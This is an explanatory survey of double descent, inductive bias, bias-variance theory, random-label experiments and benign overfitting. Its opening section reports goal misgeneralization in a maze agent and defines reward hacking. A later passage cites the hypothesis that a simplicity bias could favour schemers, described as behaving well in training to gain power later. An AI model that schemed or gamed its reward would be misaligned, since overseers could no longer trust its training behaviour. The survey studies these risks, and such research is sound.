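# Double descent, inductive bias and the goals that trained models learn

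## Inductive bias, overfitting and the problem of which rule a model learns

In double descent, a machine-learning model's error on new data first falls as the model grows, then rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. This surprised people because textbooks had long taught that a model able to fit all its training data, including the noise, would predict badly. Double descent raises the more general question of which rule training produces when many different rules fit the same examples. AI safety researchers care about the answer because a system trained towards one aim may have learned another that earned the same score.

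Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a very small case of the problem. They trained a three-layer neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. So at least two rules fit every example: go by shape, or go by position. Put a star at the top left and the rules disagree, since shape gives "star" and position gives "moon". (Counting white pixels would have worked too, because the moons were smaller.)

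The network had learned to rely on position rather than shape. The two were linked in the training pictures, so the network could not have determined from them which rule the researchers intended. It did very well on new pictures laid out like the old ones, but no better than guessing once the researchers broke the link.

The network's inductive bias must therefore have determined which rule it learned. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method choose one solution over another when both fit the training data equally well. Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, which Gordon and DesJardins quote, was "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond agreement with the examples. With the stars and moons, much of the bias came from the network's wiring. The network had a separate connection to every pixel, which makes position easy to read off. A convolutional network applies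 the same small filters all over the image, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented the network from relying on position. Every learning method needs an inductive bias, because endlessly many rules fit any finite set of examples but give different answers on other inputs.

### New cases of the same kind, and of a different kind

Generalization means doing well on cases that were not in the training data. It is in-distribution when the new cases come from the same source as the training cases, in the same proportions, as when a researcher shuffles a collection of pictures and holds some back for testing. It is out-of-distribution when the new cases come from a source that differs in some way. For example, a network trained on pictures in which most cows stand on grass can pass every test on the held-back pictures and still fail on a cow on a beach.

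Training error is an average over cases of the first kind, so *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes performance out of distribution as underspecified by definition. A held-out test does not help, because the position rule passes it. A test under changed conditions can detect only the rules that the change affects. Randomising the size of the stars and moons makes the pixel-counting rule fail but does not affect the position rule, so the tester has to know which alternative to look for. The problem is common in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gives cases from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics in which models with equally strong held-out scores behaved very differently in use.

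The same problem arises with goals when the trained system is an agent that acts and collects reward. The intended goal is what its designers want it to pursue, and a proxy goal is a different aim that earns the same score in training. In one of the maze tasks of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the agent earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which lies in a corner in most or all of the training mazes. When the cheese is in the corner, reaching the corner and reaching the cheese earn the same reward. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, some of the agents still went competently to the corner, although reaching the corner was never the goal used in training. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in new conditions after training that did not distinguish it from the intended goal.

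The reward in the maze was correct, so the failure there was not reward hacking, though people often confuse the two. In reward hacking, the stated reward differs from what the designers want, and the agent does well by the stated reward and badly by the true one, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains.

### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

Before 2017, classical learning theory dealt mostly with a simpler problem, overfitting. A flexible model overfits when it fits chance patterns in its training data and so predicts badly even on new cases of the same kind. A model underfits when it is too rigid to express the underlying pattern.

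Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, brought the mathematics of this to neural-network researchers. Imagine drawing many training sets D, all of the same size, and fitting a model f(x; D) to each. Let g(x) stand for the best possible prediction at x, and f̄(x) for the average of the fitted models' predictions there. Then the expected squared distance from the best prediction splits exactly in two:

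average over D of (f(x; D) − g(x))² = (f̄(x) − g(x))² + average over D of (f(x; D) − f̄(x))²

The first term is the squared bias, or how far off the method is on average. The second is the variance, which is how much its prediction swings from one training set to the next. Error on fresh observations has a third part, the noise in the observations themselves, and no model can remove that. ("Bias" in this sense is a measurable error. Inductive bias is a preference, and may be a good one.)

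Joining up the data points gives a curve with no bias at those points, but all the noise in the data becomes variance. Ignoring the data and always returning the same curve gives no variance but probably a lot of bias. The nearest-neighbour method, which predicts the response at x by averaging the responses of the k closest training points, ranges between these extremes. When k = 1, the prediction varies a lot from sample to sample, and when k equals the sample size, it is the same at every x.

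On this account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model becomes more flexible. It falls while bias shrinks, then rises once growing variance outweighs the reduction in bias. The best model is at the bottom of the curve. Geman and colleagues summed up the dilemma as "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance" and applied it to the size of neural networks. A network with one hidden unit will probably be unable to express the pattern, while one with enough units to fit every data point risks large variance.

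The algebra shows that the bias and variance terms add up to the error, but not that one must rise when the other falls. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) makes this point and revisits the 1992 experiments on handwritten digits. Nearest neighbours and a related smoothing method gave clean U-shaped error curves, but over roughly the last two-thirds of the range of sizes, the neural networks' variance fell as they grew. Geman and colleagues, who ran the experiments, noticed this and attributed it to incomplete convergence and early stopping. Textbooks still presented the trade-off as a general rule.

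For models with fewer parameters than data points, it remains a good rule that test error first falls and then rises as parameters are added. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) fit noisy samples of smooth curves with a growing number of polynomial terms. As long as there are fewer terms than samples, the error follows this U-shaped curve, and the number of terms needs careful tuning. The second descent comes only after the number of terms reaches the number of samples.

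### Capacity and regularization

Statistical learning theory studies overfitting by considering the model class, which is the set of rules that a method could have returned. For a network with a fixed layout, this class contains every function that some setting of the weights computes. The capacity of a class is roughly how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. The usual measure of capacity for yes-or-no labels is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, given at least one arrangement of the points. Straight lines in the plane can divide three points in all eight ways if the points don't lie on a single line, but they can't divide any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is three.

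Capacity matters because a learner picks its rule after seeing the data. For a single rule chosen beforehand, training error is an unbiased estimate of true error. But if the learner searches through enough rules, one of them will fit the data by luck. According to *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), the central theorem is that enough data will bring training error close to true error for every rule in the class at once, whatever the distribution, if and only if the class has finite capacity. Smaller capacity gives a stronger guarantee.

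*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives an upper limit of order p log p on the VC dimension of a neural network of simple on-off units with p weights. The resulting bound guarantees little unless there are at least about as many examples as weights, and many networks in use have far more weights than examples. The lack of a guarantee does not mean these networks must predict badly, since the theorem covers the worst possible distribution. Many practitioners nevertheless read the bounds as advice to keep models small.

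The other piece of advice was regularization, which means keeping a large class and adding an explicit penalty that gives up some fit to the training data for a solution that counts as less complex. The best-known penalty for networks is weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights. Krogh and Hertz, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, showed why it helps in linear networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a clearer example, a high-degree polynomial in which each coefficient is penalised more heavily the higher its power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, countless polynomials pass through all the points, and the penalty selects the line. If the data curve, the polynomial uses higher terms only as much as the fit requires. In Wilson's tests, a fifteenth-degree polynomial with this penalty did as well as or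 better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised fifteenth-degree polynomial at every data set size.

### What a short description guarantees

There is a classical bound that puts a number on the value of simplicity. Write every rule as a string of bits in some code; the length of the string is the rule's description length. Suppose that a learner returns a rule K bits long after seeing n examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples,

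true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

This is the Occam bound, named after the maxim that one should prefer the simpler hypothesis. Wilson gives a more general form, with any prior weighting of the rules in place of code lengths. For a rule fixed in advance, the chance that its training error falls more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²), by a standard result on averages called Hoeffding's inequality. The proof divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, among all the rules, giving δ × 2^(−K) to a rule of K bits. In a code where no string is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^(−K) add up to at most one, so the shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to a rule's share and solving for ε gives the square root in the bound. Each extra bit halves a rule's share, so longer rules need a wider margin.

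With K = 1,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, K ln 2 is about 693 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Their sum divided by 200,000 is 0.00348, whose square root is about 0.059. So, with 95 per cent confidence, a 1,000-bit rule that makes no mistakes on 100,000 examples will be wrong on at most 5.9 per cent of new cases. Requiring more confidence barely widens the margin, which is still under 0.06 when δ is one in a million. A longer rule widens it much more, to 0.19 at 10,000 bits and to 1 at about 288,500 bits (36 kilobytes), where the bound no longer rules out any error rate.

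The bound depends on two conditions. First, somebody must fix the code before seeing the data, since otherwise they could give the winning rule a one-bit name afterwards and get a misleadingly strong guarantee. Second, the new cases must be independent draws from the distribution that produced the training cases. In the stars and moons example, the bound would apply equally to the position rule and the shape rule. It would be correct for pictures laid out like the training ones, but it wouldn't cover a picture with a star at the top left.

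### Simple in which language?

The bound does not specify what counts as short. The shape rule takes only a few symbols in a language that has a word for "star-shaped", but in a language of pixel coordinates a star takes a long time to define and the position rule is shorter. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a rule on a universal computer, only partly solves this problem. Switching from one universal language to another changes every length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two, but that amount can easily exceed the difference between the two rules being compared. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that no fact about which individual models are simple holds across encodings.

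The bound holds for any code, even one that gives the shortest names to the most complicated rules. At most 2^K rules can have names K bits long, so one of them is unlikely to fit a large sample by luck. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the capacity theorems are similar, since their guarantees apply equally to a small class made up entirely of complicated rules. Conversely, a class of simple rules can have infinite VC dimension. The rules that label a number x by the sign of sin(ax) have only one adjustable parameter, a, but a fast enough wave can match any pattern of labels on suitably chosen points. The classical theorems are about the size of a class. They include no result that simple rules, as such, are more likely to be true, and philosophers have recently objected to explanations of deep learning that rely on such a result.

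Geman and colleagues held that learning complex tasks would be close to impossible unless designers first built in the right biases, and that more data would not remove this need. They knew that with unlimited examples the nearest-neighbour method approaches the best possible predictor for essentially any pattern, without built-in assumptions about the pattern, provided that k grows slowly enough. But they thought this was beside the point for hard problems of perception, which they believed require extrapolation beyond the examples, where such methods give "essentially unpredictable results".

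People disagree about whether that still holds for very large models, and the dispute now extends to which goals AI systems will learn. One claim is that a bias towards simplicity favours the intended goal, because that goal is the most compact account of the behaviour the designers rewarded. A second is that it favours compact goal-seeking programs with aims of their own, including schemers, which behave well in training in order to gain power later. A third is that inductive bias stops mattering with enough data and scale, because every method that fits so much evidence will arrive at much the same solution.

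## Networks that fit random labels, and the discovery of double descent, 2017–2019

In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) tested the advice to keep networks small. They trained networks with one hidden layer, without any penalty, and kept increasing the number of hidden units. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to bring training error to zero. Test error kept falling as they added more units, even when the network had more weights than there were training examples, although on the classical account the extra units should have done harm.

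Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether larger networks did better only because they were more able to express the true pattern. They trained a tiny network, with four hidden units for MNIST, and changed every label to match its output, so that four units could express the pattern perfectly. Test error still kept falling as networks grew beyond the size needed to reach zero training error, even when 5 per cent of the examples had random labels. They wrote that for large networks the vast majority of perfect fits would predict very badly, so the optimizer must have been finding unusual ones, perhaps those with small weights. Researchers now call this implicit bias, the part of the inductive bias that comes from the optimizer and is not written into the loss.

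### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, went much further with label noise. They gave every training picture in CIFAR-10 a random class, kept those labels fixed, and trained standard image networks with the usual settings. The networks fit the random labels almost perfectly and took only a few times longer than with the true ones. The researchers had expected training to stall or slow down badly, since the labels had nothing to do with the pictures. On new pictures, the networks were right about 10 per cent of the time, the same as guessing among ten classes.

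The table gives their accuracies on CIFAR-10 in percent. The regularizers were weight decay and, for the two convolutional networks (Inception and AlexNet), random cropping of the training images.

| Network | Weights | True labels, regularizers on: test | True labels, regularizers off: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
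| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The networks also fit pictures made of random noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fit all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.20 per cent of the random labels.

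One classical explanation of good test results is that the class of functions is small. A standard measure of this is Rademacher complexity. Give each of n examples a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the function h in the class that agrees best with those labels, and average the agreement over many random labellings:

average over σ of max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ)

Rademacher complexity is near 0 for a class of models that cannot fit random labels, and 1 for a class that can fit any labels. Classical bounds on the gap between training and test error grow with it. Training networks on random labels measures this quantity almost directly, and their success in fitting those labels suggests a value close to 1, at which the bound allows any test error. Bounds based on VC dimension fail in the same way. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any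 labels on n examples of d numbers each. For their version of CIFAR-10, that is about 102,000 weights, and every network in the table has more than a million.

A defender of the small-class explanation could reply that the optimizer cannot reach most of these functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that an optimizer may reach only part of the nominal class, which would make the effective capacity smaller. But ordinary training had produced the networks that fit random labels, so the reachable part was also large enough to fit noise. Between the small Inception's two unregularized runs, the gap between training and test accuracy went from 14 points to 90. Both runs used the same architecture, size and optimizer, so an explanation of the difference must also involve the labels.

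The Occam bound does depend on the labels, because it depends on the length of the particular rule that the learner returns. Under any code, almost every set of 50,000 random ten-way labels takes about 166,000 bits to reproduce. At that length the bound guarantees nothing, which is the correct result for random labels. A rule that fits the true labels could be much shorter. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that trained networks generalize because they are simple, but this explanation requires showing that the trained network is simple in a code fixed beforehand.

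Zhang and colleagues also tested the other classical explanation, explicit regularization, and concluded that it was neither necessary for good generalization nor enough to ensure it. The CIFAR-10 networks lost at most about five percentage points of test accuracy without their regularizers. The larger Inception still learned 91.18 per cent of the random labels on ImageNet with both weight decay and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

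Regularization still made a considerable difference in some runs. Without any regularizers, accuracy on new ImageNet pictures fell from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent, though guessing would have given 0.1 per cent. Data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the pictures, recovered most of the lost accuracy by itself. The small AlexNet failed to fit random labels at all when trained with weight decay. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reported follow-up experiments in which regularization made it harder for networks to memorize noise but still let them learn from real data. It also found that networks learn simple patterns first and memorize afterwards.

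In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) tested how far a perfect fit to the training data determines a network's answers on new pictures. They trained twenty convolutional networks on the same CIFAR-10 pictures from different random starting weights. With true labels, the networks largely agreed about new pictures. With random labels, they agreed on the training pictures but disagreed more and more about new ones, even as each grew more confident, and their answers for a new picture were spread evenly over the ten classes. The shared design and optimizer were enough to lead the networks to a common rule when the labels had a pattern, but the starting weights decided the answers when the labels were random.

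### Kernel machines that fit noise

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, showed that none of this required a deep network. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input x with each training input:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

The kernel K is a fixed formula for the similarity between two inputs, which decreases with distance in the two kernels used. Each training example has one coefficient αᵢ, so solving a set of linear equations gives a function that fits every label exactly. Of all the functions in the kernel's space that fit every label, this one has the smallest norm, a measure of size that is larger for rougher functions.

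Belkin and colleagues found that, on six real datasets, models that fit the training data exactly predicted new cases about as well as any model stopped earlier in training. They then corrupted some of the labels, so that no predictor could be perfect, and the models that fit exactly stayed close to the best possible error rate. The accuracy of these models was still well above chance with 80 per cent of the labels corrupted.

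They also compared how hard it was for the two kernels to fit random labels. With the Laplacian kernel, which allows sharp corners, fitting MNIST took 4 passes through the data with the true labels and 7 with random ones. With the smooth Gaussian kernel, it took 20 passes with the true labels and 873 with random ones. Yet the two kernels did about equally well on new data, so how easily a method fits noise is a poor guide to how well it predicts.

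### The double-descent curve

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues combined the old U-shaped curve and the new results into one curve in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). In their clearest example, each feature of the model is a wave across the input space with a random direction and frequency, and training adjusts only the coefficients, which set how much of each wave to add. The model needs n features to fit n training examples exactly. With more than n, many choices of coefficients fit, and Belkin and colleagues used the minimum-norm solution, the one whose coefficients form the shortest vector.

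They trained this model on 10,000 handwritten digits. As they added features, test error followed the U and peaked at 10,000 features, where the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell below the bottom of the U. The kernel machine that the model approaches as the number of features goes to infinity predicted best. They named this pattern double descent. They called the size at which an exact fit first becomes possible the interpolation threshold.

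Networks with one hidden layer gave a similar curve. With 4,000 images of digits and ten outputs, the threshold was at about 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden units. Below it, Belkin and colleagues started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one, because small networks often get stuck at poor fits. Without this step the results were noisier, but the peak was still visible. Random forests, which average many decision trees, also gave the curve, but this evidence is weaker because the horizontal axis showed the number of leaves in a tree up to the threshold and the number of trees after it. The second descent therefore came from averaging trees that already fit the data.

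Belkin and colleagues attributed the second descent to smoothness. A larger model contains more functions that fit the data, and the smallest-norm function among them is likely to be smoother. In one example they fitted ten points using 40 random features and then 4,000, and the norm fell from about 695 to 159 as the curve became visibly smoother. Norms are a much less useful guide when comparing different problems or representations. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed MNIST digits with wavelets, the norm of their exact fit rose from about 220 to 390, while its test error halved.

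The peak was easy to miss because it covers a narrow range of sizes and regularization can flatten it. The narrow range could be why Neyshabur and colleagues had seen only a steady fall. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces earlier sightings of the peak back to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues varied the number of examples for a minimum-norm linear classifier. A year later, Opper and colleagues proved, for particular settings with very many features, that performance improves on either side of the point where the numbers of examples and features are equal. In 2000, Duin published curves like Belkin's on real data. Some of these early studies also included methods with no peak, such as the linear support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes. Belkin and colleagues added evidence that the pattern extends to neural networks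 and forests.

### Deep double descent

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the peak in the kinds of network that people were using. They trained five-layer convolutional networks and ResNet18s, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They also trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, to translate German and English sentences. They varied the width of each network and in most cases trained for up to 4,000 passes through the data, without weight decay or dropout. In some runs they mislabelled 5 to 20 per cent of the training pictures.

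With label noise, test error peaked close to the width at which the networks were just able to fit their training data. Without label noise, test error only plateaued there on CIFAR-10, but it still peaked on CIFAR-100 and the translation tasks. Changes that made the training data harder to fit, such as more label noise, more examples or data augmentation, moved the peak towards larger networks.

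The same pattern could appear in a single network as it trained for longer. On CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent label noise, the test error of a large ResNet18 fell, rose around the time the network came to fit its training data, and then fell again. The error of a medium-sized network, which could only just fit the data by the end of training, followed the usual U-shaped curve, while that of a small network kept falling. In these experiments, the second descent over time appeared only in settings with at least 10 per cent label noise.

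More data could also make a model worse. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers of various sizes on 4,000 and on 18,000 translation samples. The larger set gave lower error at most sizes, but it also moved the peak in error towards larger models. Some intermediate models were well past the threshold with 4,000 samples but close to it with 18,000, and these did worse with the larger set.

To bring the three cases together, they defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure T as the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

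EMC(T) = max { n : average training error of T on n examples ≤ ε }

The average is over random draws of the examples, and they set ε at 0.1. Widening a network or training it for longer raises its EMC, while label noise lowers it. They hypothesize that raising EMC reduces test error when EMC is well below or well above the number of examples, but may reduce or increase it when the two are about equal. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity could not be used to locate the peak, because neither depends on the true labels or the length of training.

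"Deep Double Descent" acknowledges that its hypothesis is loose. It gives no principled way to choose ε and no way to predict how wide the critical region will be. Inside that region, the hypothesis allows test error to either rise or fall, so failing to find a peak does not count against it.

Whether double descent appears also depends on how error is measured. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) reports a clear double descent on CIFAR-100 in test loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, but none in the share of wrong answers. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, possibly because of early stopping and the way these models are trained.

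Nakkiran and colleagues offered an intuition for the peak. At the threshold, effectively only one model fits the training data, and forcing it to fit even slightly noisy labels ruins its overall shape. A larger network can fit the data in many ways, some of which absorb the noise and still predict well. In support, they found that a vote among five networks, each trained with different label noise, helped most near the threshold. They thought the underlying cause was a mismatch between the model and the data, and that label noise was just one way to produce it. They did not know why training finds the good fits among the many available, and left the full mechanism in deep networks an open question.

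In a blog post about the work, Nakkiran and colleagues illustrated the idea by fitting a polynomial of degree 1,000 to noisy samples of a cubic. The fit passed through every point and still followed the cubic closely. A reader replied that this result depended on how they had scaled the basis functions that made up the polynomial. Their higher-degree functions were smaller, so using them required larger coefficients, and a preference for small coefficients favoured the lower degrees. When the reader rescaled the functions to equal size, the high-degree fit overfitted badly. Nakkiran and colleagues tried the change and agreed that the scaling mattered, though their degree-10,000 curve was still fairly smooth between narrow spikes and did much better than one of degree 20.

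## Why test error peaks and falls again, and when fitting noise is harmless

Linear regression also shows double descent, and it is simple enough for an exact calculation. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) calculates its test error for large models and samples. In the simplest case, each of n training examples has p independent random features with mean zero and variance one. The response is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance σ². The squared length of the true weight vector, r², measures the strength of the signal. The model estimates the weights by least squares. If many sets of weights fit the data exactly, it takes the minimum-norm solution, which is the one gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero.

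The excess error is the average squared distance between the model's predictions on new cases and the best possible predictions. It depends on the ratio γ = p/n:

excess error = σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ below 1

excess error = r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ above 1

Below the threshold there is only variance. Above it, the first term is squared bias and the second is variance. The table gives the values for r² = 4 and σ² = 1. Its last column is for a model with a penalty on large weights, discussed below.

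| γ = p/n | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error | Squared length of the fitted weights | Excess error with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 13 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0 | no limit | no limit | no limit | 1.56 |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 10 | 10.4 | 13.6 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.11 | 3.7 | 0.51 | 3.69 |

Test error peaks because some combinations of features happen to vary very little in the training sample. At γ = 0.9, random-matrix theory predicts that the least variable combination has a spread of about a twentieth of its true value. To fit noise of size 1 along that combination, the model needs a weight of about 20. On a new case, where the combination varies by its usual amount, the prediction will be off by about 20. At γ = 2, the smallest spread among the combinations that the fit can use is back up to about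 0.4 of its true value, so fitting the noise adds much less error.

Extra features also let the model fit the same noise with smaller weights, by spreading the fit across more of them. The squared length of the fitted weights falls from 13.6 to 0.51 between γ = 1.1 and γ = 10, and the variance falls too. But n examples give information about only n directions in weight space. With ten times as many features as examples, the minimum-norm solution misses nine tenths of the signal, and its error approaches 4, the error from always predicting zero.

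The same formulas explain how more data can make a model worse. With 1,000 features, the error is 3 with 500 examples, rises to 10.4 with about 909, and falls to 1 with 2,000.

### Features that make the second descent win

In this example, the second descent does not reach as low an error as the first. The lowest error above the threshold is 3, at γ = 2, whereas a model with half as many features as examples has an error of 1. *Some Intuition Behind Double Descent*, a tutorial based on the work of Hastie and colleagues, suggests that this may be because the task changes along the curve. Every new feature carries part of the true rule, so a larger model has more to learn. By contrast, someone choosing the size of a neural network has a fixed task and wants to know whether a larger network will do it better.

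Hastie and colleagues studied two kinds of features that bring the calculation closer to that situation. In one, the response also depends on features that the model lacks, which act as extra noise. Adding features to the model leaves fewer of them out. Suppose that the model misses a share 1/(1 + γ) of the signal, with r² and σ² as before. Then no model below the threshold does better than always predicting zero, but the second descent reaches a slightly lower error, about 3.74, when the model has six times as many features as examples. The error rises again for much larger models.

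The other kind favors large models more clearly. The response depends on a few hidden quantities, and each feature is a noisy reading of them. The features are therefore highly redundant, and adding more of them averages out the noise. In simulations with 20 hidden quantities, the error fell steadily beyond the threshold and was lowest for the largest models.

A very wide neural network whose weights hardly move during training behaves much like a linear regression with one feature per weight. Each feature measures how much the output changes when that weight changes. In practice, networks usually also learn new internal features, and Hastie and colleagues warn that this could significantly change the behaviour of a model that fits its data exactly.

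### The best penalty removes the peak

Ridge regression adds λ times the squared length of the weights to the average squared training error. In the simplest case, the best penalty is λ = σ²γ/r², so it increases with the noise and the number of features per example, and decreases as the signal gets stronger. The last column of the table shows that this penalty removes the peak. At γ = 1, where the unpenalised error has no limit, the error with the penalty is 1.56. At γ = 2 the penalty cuts the error from 3 to 2.56, but at γ = 10 it makes almost no difference.

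In practice σ² and r² are unknown, but one can estimate the best penalty by leaving out each example in turn and checking how well a model trained on the rest predicts it. Hastie and colleagues proved that, for large samples in this setting, the resulting penalty does as well as the best one. Early stopping, or ending training before the fit is exact, has much the same effect as a ridge penalty. Without it, gradient descent ends at the minimum-norm solution, and in the simplest case some earlier point in training always predicts better.

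Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved the stronger result that, with independent Gaussian features and a linear true function, more examples never increase the expected error of ridge regression with the best penalty, whatever the sample size or true weights. They proved a similar result for model size when the task stays the same. The model sees d random combinations of a larger fixed set of features, and with the best penalty, raising d never increases the expected error. The error in the table still rises with γ, even with the best penalty, because there the number of true weights to estimate keeps growing.

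The same group then added different amounts of weight decay to the five-layer CIFAR-100 networks of "Deep Double Descent". The peak remained when they used too little, but when they used the best amount for each size, the error fell almost steadily as the networks grew. No single amount was best at every size, so a researcher who fixes the weight decay while varying the size may still see a peak.

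Even with a tuned penalty, more data can increase the expected error. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which each example contains only one of two features. The first feature appears in 98 per cent of examples and always comes with a response of 1. The second comes with a response of 20 or −20 at random, so it carries no information. With the best penalty, the expected error is below 8.157 with one training example and above 8.179 with two. The noisy feature needs a heavy penalty and the clean one almost none, but the same penalty applies to both. The difference in error is tiny, but it shows that the theorem depends on its assumptions about the data.

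### How a model can fit noise and still predict well

The second descent is not enough to make fitting noise harmless. At γ = 10 in the table, the noise adds only 0.11 to the error, but the model has lost most of the signal. Spreading the fit over many weights reduces the effect of the noise, but it also weakens the signal. Benign overfitting requires the signal to lie in a few directions along which the inputs vary a lot, and the noise to be spread across many others.

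Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, made this precise. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, from largest to smallest. Leave out the first k directions, and define two effective ranks for the rest:

rₖ = (sₖ₊₁ + sₖ₊₂ + …) / sₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (sₖ₊₁ + sₖ₊₂ + …)² / (sₖ₊₁² + sₖ₊₂² + …)

Both are ways of counting the remaining directions. If m directions remain and have equal variances, both ranks equal m, but if one direction accounts for nearly all the remaining variance, both are close to 1. (The rank rₖ is unrelated to the signal strength r².)

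Now let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least some constant times n. When k* is small compared with n, the noise adds an excess error of about

σ² (k*/n + n/R), where R is the value of Rₖ at k = k*

up to constant factors. The first term is the ordinary cost of estimating k* weights from n examples. The second is small when the weak directions greatly outnumber the examples and have fairly similar variances. There is also a condition for recovering the signal, which is that r₀ must be small compared with n. In other words, the total variance of the inputs must not be too large relative to their variance in the strongest direction. Overfitting is benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R all approach zero as n grows.

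For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples whose inputs have ten strong directions of variance 1 and a million weak ones of variance 0.00001. Then r₀ is 20, k* is 10 and R is a million. The noise adds about σ² × (0.01 + 0.001) to the test error, or roughly 1 per cent of the noise variance, even though the model fits every noisy response exactly. With only 2,000 weak directions, n/R would be 0.5 and the noise would raise the test error substantially.

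The fitted function in this example has a simple part and a spiky part. The simple part uses the ten strong directions and is close to an ordinary ridge regression, because the weak directions together act like a small penalty. The spiky part uses the weak directions to correct the simple part's errors on the training examples. To measure how similar two inputs are in the weak directions, we multiply their weak components direction by direction and add up the results. This gives about 10 for a training input and itself, but typically about 0.01 or −0.01 for a training input and a new one. Each correction is therefore about a thousand times larger at its own training input than at a typical new input. Together, the small effects of all 1,000 corrections add a variance of about σ²/1,000 to a prediction at a new input, which is the n/R term.

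Fitting the noise is harmless here only because new inputs vary as little in the weak directions as the training inputs did. If the variance in those directions became 1,000 times as large, the error from those directions would rise from σ²/1000 to σ². The theorem covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

Benign overfitting also requires rather special inputs. Bartlett and colleagues showed that, with infinitely many directions and fixed variances that follow sₖ = k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1), it occurs only when α = 1 and β > 1. It occurs much more easily when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. A small amount of equal noise in every input direction is then enough, provided the noise is neither too large nor exponentially small. They considered this case more typical and suggested that something similar might matter in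 deep networks. But their theorem assumes the inputs are built from independent components, which is not true even of the linear approximation to a very wide network.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

On a fixed task, the number of examples may eventually reach the number of weak directions. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) therefore classifies learning methods by their error as the number of examples grows without limit. A method is benign if its error approaches the best possible error, and catastrophic if its error grows without limit or, in classification, approaches that of random guessing. A method is tempered if its error approaches a value in between, so the noise does lasting but limited harm.

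For example, joining neighbouring noisy points with straight lines is tempered overfitting, because each point's noise affects the curve only nearby. Fitting a polynomial with just enough terms to pass through all the points is catastrophic, because it swings wildly between them. With one input variable, overfitting is benign only if the curve stays close to the true function almost everywhere and reaches each noisy point by a narrow spike.

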